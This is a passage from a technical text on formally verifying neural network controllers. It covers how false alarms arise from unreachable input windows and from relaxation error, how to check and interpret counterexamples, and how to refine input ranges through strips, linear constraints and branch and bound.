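This percentage is a poor guide to how many false alarms to expect. The policy u = 0.3 + x10 − x1, which compares the newest of the ten readings with the oldest, again has a minimum of −0.7 over the box, but a run can produce it because the reading can fall from 1 to 0 in five steps. The box gives exactly the right answer even though over 99.9 per cent of it is unreachable. The same is true of a policy that outputs the average of its readings, since its extremes occur when all ten readings are equal. By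 contrast, u = 0.3 + x10 − x9 has the toy policy's false alarm. Unreachable windows cause false alarms when the policy reacts badly to a pattern that the environment rules out, such as a sudden jump between neighbouring readings.

Recurrent policies have a related problem. As Marzari and colleagues warn, a verifier may include internal memory states that no real history produces.

### Responses that the environment never gives

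A query about several decisions can include an impossible run even when every window in it is reachable. Suppose that in the toy system a valve opening of 0.3 or more prevents the reading from rising at the next step. After the readings 0.4 and 0.5, the policy sets u to 0.4, so the next reading cannot be 0.6. The window (0.5, 0.6) can still occur in other runs, because after the readings 0.6 and 0.5 the policy sets u to only 0.2, and the reading may rise to 0.6. A query that lets the reading move by up to 0.2 after any action would include the sequence 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, which is impossible even though both of its windows are reachable.

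When the exact transitions are too complex to write down, Eliyahu and colleagues deliberately use a rule that permits every possible step and perhaps some impossible ones. A proof under this rule is sound, but a counterexample may contain a step that cannot happen. In their Aurora queries, each new window must contain the old entries, shifted by one place, and the neural network's output determines the new sending rate. The rule doesn't constrain how delay and loss respond to that rate, so it permits a run in which half of the packets are lost no matter how much Aurora slows down.

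A low enough sending rate would end the loss on a link that loses packets only through overload, but a faulty radio link could lose half of its packets at any rate. Whether a response counts as impossible therefore depends on which environments the engineer wants to cover. A stricter rule would produce fewer false alarms but would reintroduce the model of the environment that the engineer had hoped to avoid. Queries about a single decision do not have this problem because they involve no next step.

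### Error inside the network

Relaxation error can occur even if every input is reachable. Consider a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and two hidden units that both compute ReLU(x). Its output is the first unit minus the second, so it is always 0. Interval arithmetic gives each unit the range [0, 1], then subtracts the ranges as if the units could vary independently, which gives an output range of [−1, 1]. The network meets a requirement that the output be at least −0.5, but these bounds are too loose to prove it.

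*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes how this loss arises for small input ranges. Each path from an input to the output contributes the product of the derivatives along it. The network's true sensitivity is the sum of these signed contributions, while interval bounds add up their absolute values. In the example, the two paths contribute 1 and −1, so the true sensitivity is 0 but the interval method uses 2. Multiplying 2 by the input range's radius of 0.5 gives the computed radius of 1.

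Splitting the input range reduces the error. If the verifier divides [0, 1] into N equal cells, each unit's range within a cell has width 1/N, and the output bounds shrink to −1/N and 1/N. A hundred cells are enough to prove that the output is at least −0.01. But the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Dividing each of ten inputs into 100 parts gives 10²⁰ cells, and halving each of Aurora's 30 inputs gives more than a billion. Good verifiers split only where it helps most, but Marzari and colleagues note that the number of verifier calls can still grow exponentially in the worst case. A method that tracks linear relations needs no splitting in the one-input example, because x cancels in its calculation.

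Splitting the input range into smaller cells does not remove the toy policy's false alarm, because one cell always contains the window (1, 0), where the action is −0.7. Unreachable windows and relaxation error also tend to produce different answers from a verifier. An unreachable window can be a valid counterexample, because the network does give the forbidden output there. Relaxation error produces no such input, so a tool that checks its counterexamples will usually report the query as undecided.

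Unreachable windows can also make relaxation error worse. The network with two hidden neurons from the first section had a computed lower bound of −3 and a true minimum of −2.2 when p and q ranged over [−1, 1]. Suppose neither input is ever negative in deployment. Over [0, 1], the first neuron's value g lies between 1 and 8, and the second neuron's value h lies between −6 and −1. The first ReLU is then always on and the second always off, so the output is 3g and the interval bounds of 3 and 24 are exact. The wider box added inputs that never occur and also loosened the bounds by making both neurons unstable.

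### How the looseness grows with length

Xie and Alanwar measured how interval bounds behave as a sequence model reads a longer context. Their setting resembles a box of windows, because every position has its own range and the values can occur in any combination. They define looseness as the loss that the interval method reports divided by the loss that the model's true sensitivity would suggest. In the models where each step multiplies the stored value by a number between 0 and 1, so that old information fades, looseness stayed flat as the context grew, though the bounds could still be very loose. This result covers only small perturbations and the lengths they tested, and it does not follow from their theorems.

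In other models, the bounds grow without limit although the true values do not. One of Xie and Alanwar's examples stores two numbers, which can be treated as a point on a plane. Each step rotates the point by 45 degrees, moves it to 85 per cent of its distance from the origin, and adds an input between −ε and ε times a fixed vector. The point never gets further than about 4.7ε from the origin. The bounds, however, are upright squares, and a square rotated by 45 degrees fits only inside an upright square 1.41 times as wide. Even with the shrinkage, each step multiplies the width by 0.85 × 1.41, or 1.2, before adding the input. The computed radius after t steps is 2.5ε(1.2ᵗ − 1), which is about 13ε after ten steps and 23,000ε after fifty. This is called the wrapping effect. Disks avoid it here because a rotated disk keeps its shape.

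The wrapping effect also appears when a verifier follows a controlled system through time. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) studied a simulated rover that drives towards a goal with an obstacle in its path. They computed the set of starting states that might lead to a collision, using their own method and an established tool, NNV 2.0, which draws a new box around its set at every step. Shen and Chou made a similar comparison for a quadrotor drone, dividing the volume of their computed sets by the volume that sampled runs covered. The table gives the ratios as the horizon, the length of time covered, increases to five times its initial value.

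| Computation | 1× | 2× | 3× | 4× | 5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover, NNV 2.0 against the tighter method | 1.86 | 2.38 | 2.79 | 3.15 | 3.17 |
| Quadrotor with a neural controller | 1.86 | 2.16 | 3.83 | 3.87 | 18.62 |
| The same, with the starting set split into 8 | 1.92 | 2.98 | 3.83 | 3.04 | 6.24 |
| Learned model of the quadrotor | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.88 | 1.89 | 1.89 |

The rover's horizons range from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. The rover's ratios probably understate the looseness, because the tighter method also over-approximates. They are ratios of three-dimensional volumes, so a ratio of 3.17 corresponds to a set about 47 per cent wider in each dimension if the excess is spread evenly. A more precise mode of NNV 2.0, which avoids the box at every step, lowered the ratio at one second from 2.38 to 2.04 but became intractable for longer horizons.

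The quadrotor ratios are medians with two opposing biases. Sampled runs miss some reachable states, which makes the computed sets look looser than they are. The ratios also exclude every case in which the computed volume became infinite, which makes the method look better. For the neural controller, the volume became infinite in 42 per cent of cases without splitting and 24 per cent with it. The learned model did much better over the same range of horizons, so the growth depends heavily on the system and the method.

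A verifier can limit this growth by keeping track of how later states depend on earlier ones. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a tool that does this. CLIPPER first computes a box for every step, which discards these dependencies, and then calculates tighter bounds where a check fails. The paper compares six tools on twelve control tasks lasting 10 to 50 steps. The requirements hold in eight of the tasks. CLIPPER proved six of these, and the other tools proved one to five, partly because some don't support every task. On a 50-step task with a simple wheeled vehicle, the proof took 13 seconds with the fastest tool and four and a half hours with the slowest, and two tools reached no conclusion.

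The bounds in a coverage proof don't loosen from one decision to the next, because each decision starts again from the same box. They can still loosen as the window gets longer, because each added entry gives the network more inputs that the verifier treats as independent.

### A study in which most failures were real

When a proof over a wide set fails, the excess histories may not be the cause, as Genin, Papusha and colleagues (2021) show in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*. They trained a small network to avoid collisions in a simplified two-dimensional game. Two aircraft fly towards each other at the same constant horizontal speed, and each chooses a vertical acceleration at every step. The intruder tries to hit the other aircraft, which has a somewhat larger maximum acceleration and has to escape while changing altitude as little as possible.

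Genin and colleagues divided the possible situations into 23.2 million cubes according to relative altitude, relative vertical speed and the time left before the aircraft meet horizontally. In most cubes, either every action leaves a safe option for the next step or no action can guarantee safety, so the network's current choice does not decide the outcome. They therefore checked only the 185,000 "critical" cubes, about 1 in 125, in which the right action preserves safety and the wrong one may not.

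The verifier proved 21,400 of the critical cubes safe, or about 12 per cent. Of the roughly 163,600 that remained, more than 90 per cent contained a counterexample, and experiments confirmed that these cubes could lead to collisions. Over-approximation alone might explain the failed proofs in at most about 16,400 cubes, or 9 per cent of the critical ones. Most of the failed proofs therefore reflected real faults in the network, unlike the violations in the toy policy, which were all false alarms.

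The cubes describe only the current situation, so this study could not produce false alarms from impossible combinations of past readings. Its low share of false alarms may therefore not carry over to policies that use a history. Genin and colleagues also sampled encounters at random and found that only 9.9 per cent ever entered a critical cube. This suggests that the faults would seldom matter in ordinary encounters, but they could matter more often if an intruder deliberately steered towards them.

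## Deciding what a counterexample shows

Most of the failed proofs in the collision-avoidance study reflected real faults, while every violation of the toy policy's requirement was a false alarm. An engineer with a single counterexample can't tell from its appearance which kind it is, but four checks help:

1. Run the reported window through the real network and see whether the forbidden output appears.
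2. Compare the window with known facts that link its entries.
3. Search for a run that produces the window.
4. If there is one, estimate how often runs produce this window or similar ones.

The first check needs only the network. Each later check usually takes more work than the one before it and relies on more assumptions about the environment.

### Replaying the window

If the original network gives an acceptable output on the counterexample, the reported violation came from relaxation error or, occasionally, from rounding. This happens mostly with tools that search a simplified network. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) describes a method that merges neurons with similar effects on the output, then verifies the smaller network. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the method tries the same input on the original network. If the violation disappears, the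 method refines the smaller network and repeats the query.

If replaying a reported counterexample shows no violation, this rules out a violation only for that window of inputs, and the query remains undecided. For example, suppose a tool reports that the two-neuron network from the first section violates the requirement y ≥ −2 at p = −1, q = 1. Replaying that input gives y = 9, which meets the requirement, but the network still violates it at p = −1, q = 0.2, where y = −2.2.

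Replay is less reliable when the output is very close to the forbidden region. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the same counterexample can give different outputs on different hardware. Earlier competitions therefore accepted small deviations from the specification. But a tolerance on the inputs enlarges the input box, so one tool could prove a property that another refuted, and both would count as correct.

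Ladner and colleagues closed this gap in 2026. The input must now lie exactly within its ranges, and the organisers compute the output with fixed software versions. If that output misses the forbidden region by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the organisers do not use the result to penalise another tool's proof. An engineer can follow the same rule and replay the input on the deployed software and hardware. A result this close mainly shows that the policy has no safety margin at that window.

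### Checking facts that link the entries

A window that passes replay shows what the network does, but its entries may be impossible in combination. The toy policy's counterexample (1, 0) cannot occur if readings change by at most 0.2 per step and none go missing. The conflict is less obvious in Pensieve, the video controller, where a piece's download time multiplied by its throughput gives its size. A window that pairs 10 seconds with 8 megabits per second implies a piece of 80 megabits, which is impossible if the largest piece on the server is 20 megabits.

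Any facts used to rule out a counterexample as impossible must hold for the values the software records, including padding and replacements for lost readings. A pattern that has always held in the logs is not enough, since it shows only that exceptions are rare.

If the window in a counterexample contradicts a reliable fact, the engineer can dismiss it as a false alarm. Dismissing it does not prove the requirement, because the verifier returned only one window that violates the requirement, and others may be consistent with the fact. The engineer has to add the fact to the query and run it again, as the next section describes.

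### Searching for a run

A window can obey every known fact and still be unreachable. One way to check whether it is reachable is to work backwards. Suppose the toy policy must keep the valve opening u at or below 0.45, and the verifier returns the window (0.5, 0.7), where u is 0.5. Assume again that an opening of 0.3 or more stops the reading from rising at the next step. For the reading to rise from 0.5 to 0.7, the previous opening must have been below 0.3, so the reading before 0.5 must have been higher than 0.5. It could have been 0.6. A run that starts steady at 0.6, falls to 0.5 and rises to 0.7 has openings of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, so the violation is real.

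Bak and Tran's backward search on ACAS Xu works the same way. At each step, it keeps only the earlier positions in which the rounded version would have given the turn command that leads towards the collision, and it stops once the aircraft are far enough apart for an encounter to begin. Bak and Tran then replay the encounter from a point well inside the resulting set, and they make the rounding finer and search again if the aircraft miss each other.

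The usefulness of a search depends on how accurately it describes the environment. If the rule for what can follow each action is permissive, as in the queries of Eliyahu and colleagues, the engineer must check whether each step of any run the search finds could really occur. Eliyahu and colleagues also let Aurora start from any window, because a congestion controller should cope with any conditions. Every window therefore counts as reachable in their model, which is useful for proofs but cannot show whether a real connection would produce a particular history.

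Finding a genuine run that contains the counterexample shows that the stepwise requirement fails in deployment. Eliyahu and colleagues suggest training the policy for longer, adding the counterexample to its training data, or writing a rule that overrides the policy in such cases. The violation may still be harmless, so the engineer can continue the run to see whether anything goes wrong.

If the run does end in harm, the decision that needs correcting may have come several steps earlier. *VESPA* (2026), a method for repairing policies, therefore uses the recorded actions to trace violating states back to earlier ones and trains on those instead, because recovery is no longer possible from the violating states. Failures to reach a goal must be traced back much further, because they become apparent only at the end of the run.

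### When the search finds nothing

Failing to find a violating run does not prove that none exists. Eliyahu and colleagues search runs up to a fixed length, so they can miss a violation that takes one more step. Random simulation has no such limit, but it can miss rare violations. When Bak and Tran simulated encounters in which the aircraft were also changing altitude relative to each other, they found an average of 0.07 collisions per 1.5 million runs. If collisions occur independently, about 93 per cent of batches of that size would contain none, even though the system is unsafe.

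The simulations were also misleading about the speeds at which collisions can occur. In 150 million of these encounters, the aircraft carrying the system was never flying faster than 343 feet per second when it collided, but the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second. At constant altitude, the corresponding speeds were 452 and 882.

Showing that a window is unreachable requires a proof, such as an inductive invariant that excludes it. If the toy system never loses a reading, the set of windows whose entries differ by at most 0.2 is such an invariant, and it excludes (1, 0). A proof can also combine forward and backward computations, as *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) does. If a set containing every state reachable in five steps does not overlap the set of states that could lead to the window, no run reaches the window through a state in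 the first set. Without a proof, the engineer has to treat the window as possible.

### Estimating how often it happens

With continuous measurements, the chance of seeing exactly the reported window is practically zero, even if similar windows occur every minute. The probability estimate therefore has to cover a region around that window in which the policy also violates the requirement. The engineer can find such a region by testing nearby windows, then count how often logged or simulated runs enter it.

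Sampling windows uniformly from the box would give a wrong answer, because almost a quarter of the toy policy's square violates u ≥ 0 but no run without missing readings enters that part. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the same effect in policies with internal memory. Sampling memory states uniformly gave much higher violation rates than sampling only states that a real history could plausibly produce.

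Even results from sampling complete runs depend on assumptions about how the system will be used. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) warns that conclusions from simulation depend strongly on how well the sampled conditions represent real operation. For example, an earlier evaluation of ACAS Xu with realistic manoeuvres and noisy sensors put the chance of a near mid-air collision at about 1 in 10,000. Bak and Tran's simulations, which sampled starting conditions uniformly under idealised assumptions, gave about 1 in 88,000 at constant altitude.

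Counterexamples can still be hard to interpret when a verifier is combined with a probability model. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* divides the inputs into cells and uses a verifier to find every action the network might choose in each. It then assumes that any point in a cell could lead to any of those actions, which adds error to the estimated probability of failure. A low estimate can justify fixing other faults first, but the requirement still does not hold.

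### Two ways an abstract path can fail

Some verifiers carry out several of these checks automatically. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) does this for policies that solve planning problems, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages by truck. Predicate abstraction groups all states in which a list of yes-or-no questions, called predicates, have the same answers. It links one group to another if the policy's action can lead from at least one state in the first to a state in the second. The policy is safe if no chain of links leads from the start to an unsafe group. A chain that does reach an unsafe group may be spurious, meaning that no run follows it.

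The toy system illustrates one reason. Group its states by the newest reading: low (below 0.2), middle (0.2 to 0.8) and high (above 0.8). A reading can rise from 0.1 to 0.3, which links low to middle, and from 0.7 to 0.9, which links middle to high. The grouped states therefore contain a two-step path from low to high. No policy can produce that path in the system itself, because its transitions can raise a reading by at most 0.4 in two steps.

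A chain can also fail because of the policy's decision. Suppose every run starts with the readings 0.6 and 0.7. The next reading could be 0.9 if the valve were open by less than 0.3, but the policy sets u to 0.4, which prevents the rise. The link from middle to high exists only because of other states in the middle group, such as 0.75 followed by 0.7, where the policy sets u to 0.25 and the reading can rise.

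Vinzent and colleagues check the transitions first because this doesn't involve the network and needs little computation. They test increasingly long prefixes of the chain to see whether any starting state allows those transitions. If the whole chain is possible, they take one concrete path and run the policy on each of its states. If the policy chooses the required action every time, the path is a real unsafe run. Otherwise, the policy's decision rules out that path.

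The second check is incomplete, because the policy might choose the same moves from a different starting state. An exact test would need a copy of the network for every step. Vinzent and colleagues instead add predicates that separate the states involved, then search again. They prove that this loop always ends with the right answer, because there are finitely many states and every round separates at least two that were grouped together.

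With a limit of 12 hours per policy, the method proved 14 of 27 policies safe and 6 unsafe, while the general-purpose tool nuXmv proved none safe. The usual cause of failure depended on the task. For one sliding-tile puzzle policy, 12 of 66 rounds dealt with the policy's decisions, compared with 20 of 22 for one of the truck policies. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) notes that predicate abstraction needs the network's internals and a formal model of the task, so unlike the coverage argument, it can't work without an environment model.

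### Widening a counterexample

Knowing which entries of a window cause the violation also helps. Vinzent, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, study a similar question when choosing predicates. They compare a state in which the policy chooses the required action with one in which it does not. They then let variables move part of the way from the first state towards the second and use a verifier to check whether the decision can change. Variables that can move without changing the decision are irrelevant over that distance. Choosing predicates this way sometimes made the search faster, but no version was clearly best.

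The same idea can show whether the strange features of a counterexample matter. Suppose the policy u = 0.3 + x10 − x1 reads ten values, and the verifier returns the window 0.9, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0.2. The action is −0.4, which violates u ≥ 0, but the readings jump by more than the sensor's limit allows. The eight middle readings have no effect on the action, so replacing them with a gradual fall from 0.9 to 0.2 gives a reachable window with the same violation. The verifier can return any values that satisfy the query, however unlikely, so the strange features of a counterexample may be irrelevant to the violation.

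To test this on a real network, the engineer lets some inputs vary freely and uses the verifier to search for a window in this larger set where the policy behaves acceptably. If there is none, every window in the set is a violation, including every reachable one. If there is one, some of the freed inputs may matter, and the engineer can try freeing fewer.

whiRL 2.0, the tool that Amir and colleagues built, lets a user free chosen inputs in this way. Its usual purpose is to simplify proofs. A requirement that holds for every value of the freed inputs also holds for the original query, but a counterexample may use values that the original query excluded, in which case the tool returns to the original query.

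Amir and colleagues used this feature to explain earlier counterexamples from DeepRM, a policy that assigns processors and memory to jobs on a computing cluster. The cluster had 10 units of each resource and a queue of five jobs. At each step, DeepRM gives a probability to scheduling each of the five jobs and to waiting. Eliyahu and colleagues had required it to wait when all resources were in use and the queue held five small jobs, which need one unit of each resource for one step. A second requirement was the same but for five large jobs, which need the whole cluster for 20 steps. The verifier found counterexamples to both requirements within seconds.

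These counterexamples reflect a general pattern, although they might look like outliers because they involve a completely full cluster and a queue of identical jobs. Amir and colleagues kept the queue filled with identical jobs, either all small or all large, and let the inputs for processor and memory use range freely. In a few seconds, whiRL 2.0 proved that DeepRM always gives scheduling job 2 a higher probability than waiting. For these queues, waiting is therefore never its most probable action, whether the cluster is empty or full.

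DeepRM had passed a requirement that it not prefer to wait when all resources are free and the queue holds small jobs. The result also changes how to interpret that pass. DeepRM meets the requirement because it never prefers to wait with small jobs in the queue, even when it should.

The proof does not cover queues of mixed jobs, and it does not show that job 2 is always the first choice, since another job could have an even higher probability. It also does not show how often the cluster is full while five identical jobs are waiting. That depends on the workload, and it could happen every day on a cluster that runs large batches of identical jobs.

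## Refining the ranges without weakening the guarantee

An engineer who has dismissed a counterexample as a false alarm still has to prove the requirement. The usual next step is refinement, which means replacing the box with tighter sets and running the verifier again. If the tighter sets leave out a reachable window with a bad action, the proof does not cover the deployed system. Lost sensor readings created the same risk for the toy system.

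### The no-loss rule

Refining the box doesn't weaken the guarantee if the refined sets together still contain every reachable window. Suppose the sets B₁ to Bₘ replace the box, and the verifier proves that every window in each of them leads to an acceptable action. Each window of each run lies in at least one of these sets, so the coverage argument still holds. The sets may overlap, and they don't have to fill the original box.

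An engineer can satisfy the rule by splitting the box into smaller boxes, or cells, that together cover it, or by removing windows that violate a constraint after proving that every reachable window satisfies it. Removing windows that are reachable but rare breaks the rule, because the guarantee then holds only if those windows don't occur.

When a range is split into cells, rounding can leave gaps between them. If the cells for a range from 0 to 1 are [0, 0.33], [0.34, 0.66] and [0.67, 1], none of them contains 0.335. Neighbouring cells should share their boundary. Overlaps are harmless apart from the duplicated work. CLIPPER, the tool that Akinwande and colleagues built for control systems, approximates a system's physics on a grid. When a split falls between two grid lines, the tool widens its approximation to the nearest line, so the two halves overlap.

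### Ten strips for the toy policy

Splitting the ranges cannot by itself remove the toy policy's false alarm at (1, 0). So a proof of u ≥ 0 also needs the limit of 0.2 on the change per step, which holds if no readings go missing. Several boxes can approximate this limit, although a single box cannot express it.

Divide the range of x1 into strips of width w. In the strip where x1 lies between a and a + w, the limit guarantees that x2 is at least a − 0.2. The lowest action in the strip therefore satisfies

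u ≥ 0.3 + (a − 0.2) − (a + w) = 0.1 − w.

Ten strips of width 0.1 are enough to prove that u ≥ 0. In the strip where x1 lies between 0.6 and 0.7, for example, x2 is at least 0.4, so the lowest action is 0.3 + 0.4 − 0.7 = 0. The strip still contains some impossible windows, such as (0.7, 0.4), but the policy's action is acceptable there too. Twenty strips would give the stronger bound u ≥ 0.05, and narrower strips bring the bound arbitrarily close to the true minimum of 0.1.

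Strips of unequal width can cover the range with fewer strips than equal ones. Since x2 can never be negative, a single strip can cover x1 from 0 to 0.3, and seven more of width 0.1 cover the rest.

A solver that accepts linear constraints needs no strips at all. Every window that obeys the limit satisfies x1 − x2 − 0.2 ≤ 0, so adding this quantity to u cannot raise it:

u ≥ u + (x1 − x2 − 0.2) = 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1.

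One query therefore gives the exact minimum. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) does the same for any linear function over a box with one linear constraint. It multiplies the constraint by a number β ≥ 0, adds it to the function, and finds the β that gives the highest lower bound. For the toy policy, that bound is 0.3 − 0.2β − |1 − β|. It equals −0.7 at β = 0, where the constraint has no effect, rises to 0.1 at β = 1, and then falls. The bound is always piecewise linear in β, so the method only has to check the points where the pieces meet. Verifiers bound a nonlinear neural network with linear functions, and the same calculation applies to those functions.

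Engineers cannot write such a constraint in the first version of VNN-LIB, so if their tools read only that version, they have to change the network instead. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark in which an added connection copies the network's inputs to its output, so the specification can refer to them there. For the toy policy, an engineer could make x1 − x2 a second output and search for windows where u is below 0 and the second output is at most 0.2.

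### How much depends on the constant

If readings can change by up to d per step, the lowest action is 0.3 − d, and strips of width w give a lower bound of 0.3 − d − w. If the true limit is d = 0.25, the bound is 0.05 − w, so ten strips are no longer enough.

| Limit per step | Lowest action | Bound from ten strips | Equal strips needed for u ≥ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 20 |
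| 0.29 | 0.01 | −0.09 | 100 |
| 0.30 | 0 | −0.10 | no number is enough |
| 0.35 | −0.05 | −0.15 | the requirement is false |

The number of strips needed grows as the policy's safety margin shrinks. At a limit of 0.30 the requirement holds with no margin, so strips of any width fail to prove it, but a query with the linear constraint still does.

A wrong constant in the query is more dangerous than a failed proof because nothing reveals it. If the engineer enters 0.2 but the sensor can change by 0.35, the verifier still proves the requirement, even though the deployed policy outputs −0.05 at the window (0.8, 0.45). Repeating the query with looser constants is a sensible precaution. Here the proof holds up to 0.30, so the engineer can still rely on the result if 0.2 is only a rough estimate.

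Strips also work for constraints that are not linear. For example, if no piece of Pensieve's video exceeds 20 megabits, the throughput is at most 5 megabits per second in a strip where the download took 4 to 5 seconds. A verifier that accepts only boxes can use this limit, even though it cannot express the product of download time and throughput.

### Branch and bound

Verifiers automate splitting with a procedure called branch and bound. The verifier keeps a list of unresolved cells, starting with the original set. It takes a cell from the list and computes bounds on the network's output. If the bounds prove the requirement, it discards the cell. If it finds an input that violates the requirement, it reports the input and stops. Otherwise it splits the cell in two and puts both halves on the list. When the list is empty, the requirement holds throughout the original set, because every window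 of a split cell lies in at least one of its halves.

Suppose branch and bound repeatedly halves the range of x1 in the toy problem and raises the lower limit of x2 in each half as above. The cell with x1 between 0 and 0.25 passes as a whole. The rest of the range passes only when it is split into 12 cells of width 1/16. The program computes bounds 25 times in total, once for each of these 13 cells and once for each of the 12 cells it had to split.

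A verifier can also split on the state of a neuron instead of an input. The network with two hidden neurons from the first section shows how this works. Its output is y = 3·ReLU(g) − ReLU(h), with g = 2p + 5q + 1 and h = −4p + q − 2, and both inputs lie between −1 and 1. Interval bounds gave y ≥ −3, too low to prove the requirement y ≥ −2.5. Three cases cover every input:

- If g ≤ 0, the first ReLU outputs 0. Since p is at least −1, the condition g ≤ 0 forces q ≤ 0.2. Then h is at most 4 + 0.2 − 2 = 2.2, so y ≥ −2.2.
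- If g ≥ 0 and h ≤ 0, then y = 3g, which is at least 0.
- If g ≥ 0 and h ≥ 0, then y = 3g − h = 2.8g + 4.4p + 2.2, which is at least −4.4 + 2.2 = −2.2.

This proves the requirement. The first case succeeds only because the calculation uses the condition on g to restrict the input q. If q could still be as high as 1, h could reach 3, and the bound would be −3 again. β-CROWN, a method built into α,β-CROWN, therefore adds multiples of such conditions to its bounds, much as the toy calculation added the limit on change.

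A ReLU network has finitely many combinations of neuron states, so splitting on neurons eventually ends if the verifier solves each combination exactly. Splitting on inputs may never end, as the toy policy with a limit of 0.30 shows.

### Choosing what to split

The choice of which input to split can matter more than the speed of computing the bounds. The earlier policy u = 0.3 + x10 − x9 reads ten values but uses only the last two. Dividing the range of x9 into ten strips is enough to prove u ≥ 0 under the limit of 0.2. A program that always splits the widest input would narrow all ten inputs together, and a grid with ten intervals per input has 10¹⁰ cells. Akinwande and colleagues say this rule takes little computation but ignores how the network uses its inputs. A better rule uses the sensitivities that the verifier has already computed to estimate how much each split would improve the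 bound. That estimate is 0 for the eight unused inputs.

To choose which neuron to split, α,β-CROWN by default shortlists candidates using a quick estimate of this kind. It then computes the bounds each shortlisted split would give and picks the split with the best bounds.

Another approach, used in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, is to evaluate the network at the corners of a cell. The goal is to find cells in which the network chooses only one action. If two corners give different actions, the program can split the cell without the much slower call to the verifier. The pattern of actions at the corners also suggests which input to split. The method suits controllers with few inputs, because the number of corners doubles with each additional input.

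No rule avoids the growth in the number of cells if the policy depends on the whole window. Suppose a proof needs strips of width 0.1 for each of nine successive readings, which makes 10⁹ cells without a constraint. With the limit of 0.2, each reading after the first can lie in only about five strips, given the previous reading's strip. That leaves 10 × 5⁸ cells, or about 3.9 million, and every further reading multiplies the number by five. Stating the limit as linear constraints adds only two constraints per reading, although the solver may still have to split on neurons.

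Benchmarks for long windows often avoid the problem by varying only a few inputs. Ladner and colleagues include networks from Collins Aerospace that estimate an aircraft component's remaining life from a window of sensor readings. These networks have 400 to 800 inputs, but in the robustness queries only 2 to 16 of them change, by 5 to 40 per cent. Such a query can be tractable, but it covers only windows close to one recorded example.

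### Refining from counterexamples

Counterexamples can show where the box needs refining. Counterexample-guided refinement turns this into a loop:

1. Ask the verifier for a violation in the current set. If it proves there is none, stop.
2. Check the reported window with the tests in the previous section. If a run can produce it and the network violates the requirement there, stop, because the fault is real.
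3. If the violation came from relaxation error, split the cell that contains it.
4. If the window is unreachable, find a proved constraint that excludes it, add the constraint to the query, and start again.

The toy policy needs two rounds. The verifier first returns (1, 0), the engineer adds the limit of 0.2, and the verifier proves the requirement on the second query. A useful constraint removes a whole region of impossible windows, because if the engineer removed only (1, 0), the verifier could return (1, 0.001) next.

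The loop can also end by finding a real fault. For the policy u = 0.3 + x10 − x1 from the previous section, adding the limit on change rules out the wildly jumping window, and a run can produce the next counterexample.

The loop is not guaranteed to end when inputs are continuous. Each round may remove some impossible windows and leave others, and the engineer may be unable to prove the fact that would remove them all. Every added constraint needs the same proof, including one the engineer is tempted to add only because it removes the latest counterexample.

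Programs can sometimes derive the constraints themselves. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* does this when it works backwards from a target set to the states that could lead to it. It builds on an earlier algorithm, DRIP, which computes a rough set of such states and then repeats the calculation over that set alone.

Suppose a state x lies between −10 and 10, the controller outputs u = −x/2, the next state is x + u, and we want to find every x whose next state is between 4 and 5. Over the whole domain, u lies between −5 and 5, so the candidates range from x = 4 − 5 = −1 to x = 5 + 5 = 10. Over [−1, 10], u is at most 0.5, which raises the lowest candidate to 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. Repeating the calculation over each new range raises it to 5.75, then 6.875, and it approaches the true value of 8. No round excludes a state that leads to a value between 4 and 5, because each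 starts from a range already proved to contain all such states.

### Refining only where a proof fails

*Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes an early way to use a failed proof without a concrete counterexample. The method takes the region where the computed bounds still permit a violation and uses that region's constraints to tighten the bounds. If the region turns out to be empty, the property is proved.

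One of their examples has two inputs, p and q, between −1 and 1, and two outputs, y₁ = ReLU(p − q) and y₂ = ReLU(p + q + 2.5). The requirement is y₂ > y₁. The second ReLU is always on. For the first, a straight line above the ReLU gives y₁ ≤ 0.5(p − q) + 1, so

y₂ − y₁ ≥ 0.5p + 1.5q + 1.5.

The lowest value of this bound is −0.5, which is too low to prove the requirement. But a violation is possible only where the bound is 0 or less, which requires p ≤ 0 and q ≤ −2/3. In this smaller region, p − q lies between −1/3 and 1, so a tighter line fits above the ReLU. The new lower bound on y₂ − y₁ is 0.25, which proves the requirement.

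The smaller region leaves out many reachable inputs without breaking the no-loss rule, because the first bound already proved the requirement for every input that the method removed. Those inputs therefore form a finished cell.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers, checking whether small changes to a handwritten digit could change the network's answer. The method proved 35 of 50 properties on a network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons, compared with 14 for the bounds alone. It proved 36 instead of 25 on the largest network tested, which had nine layers of 200 neurons, but took about two and a half hours per property on average. On the smaller network, 15 properties were still unproved after up to five rounds. Raising the limit to 20 rounds settled two of them, and raising it to 50 settled no others.

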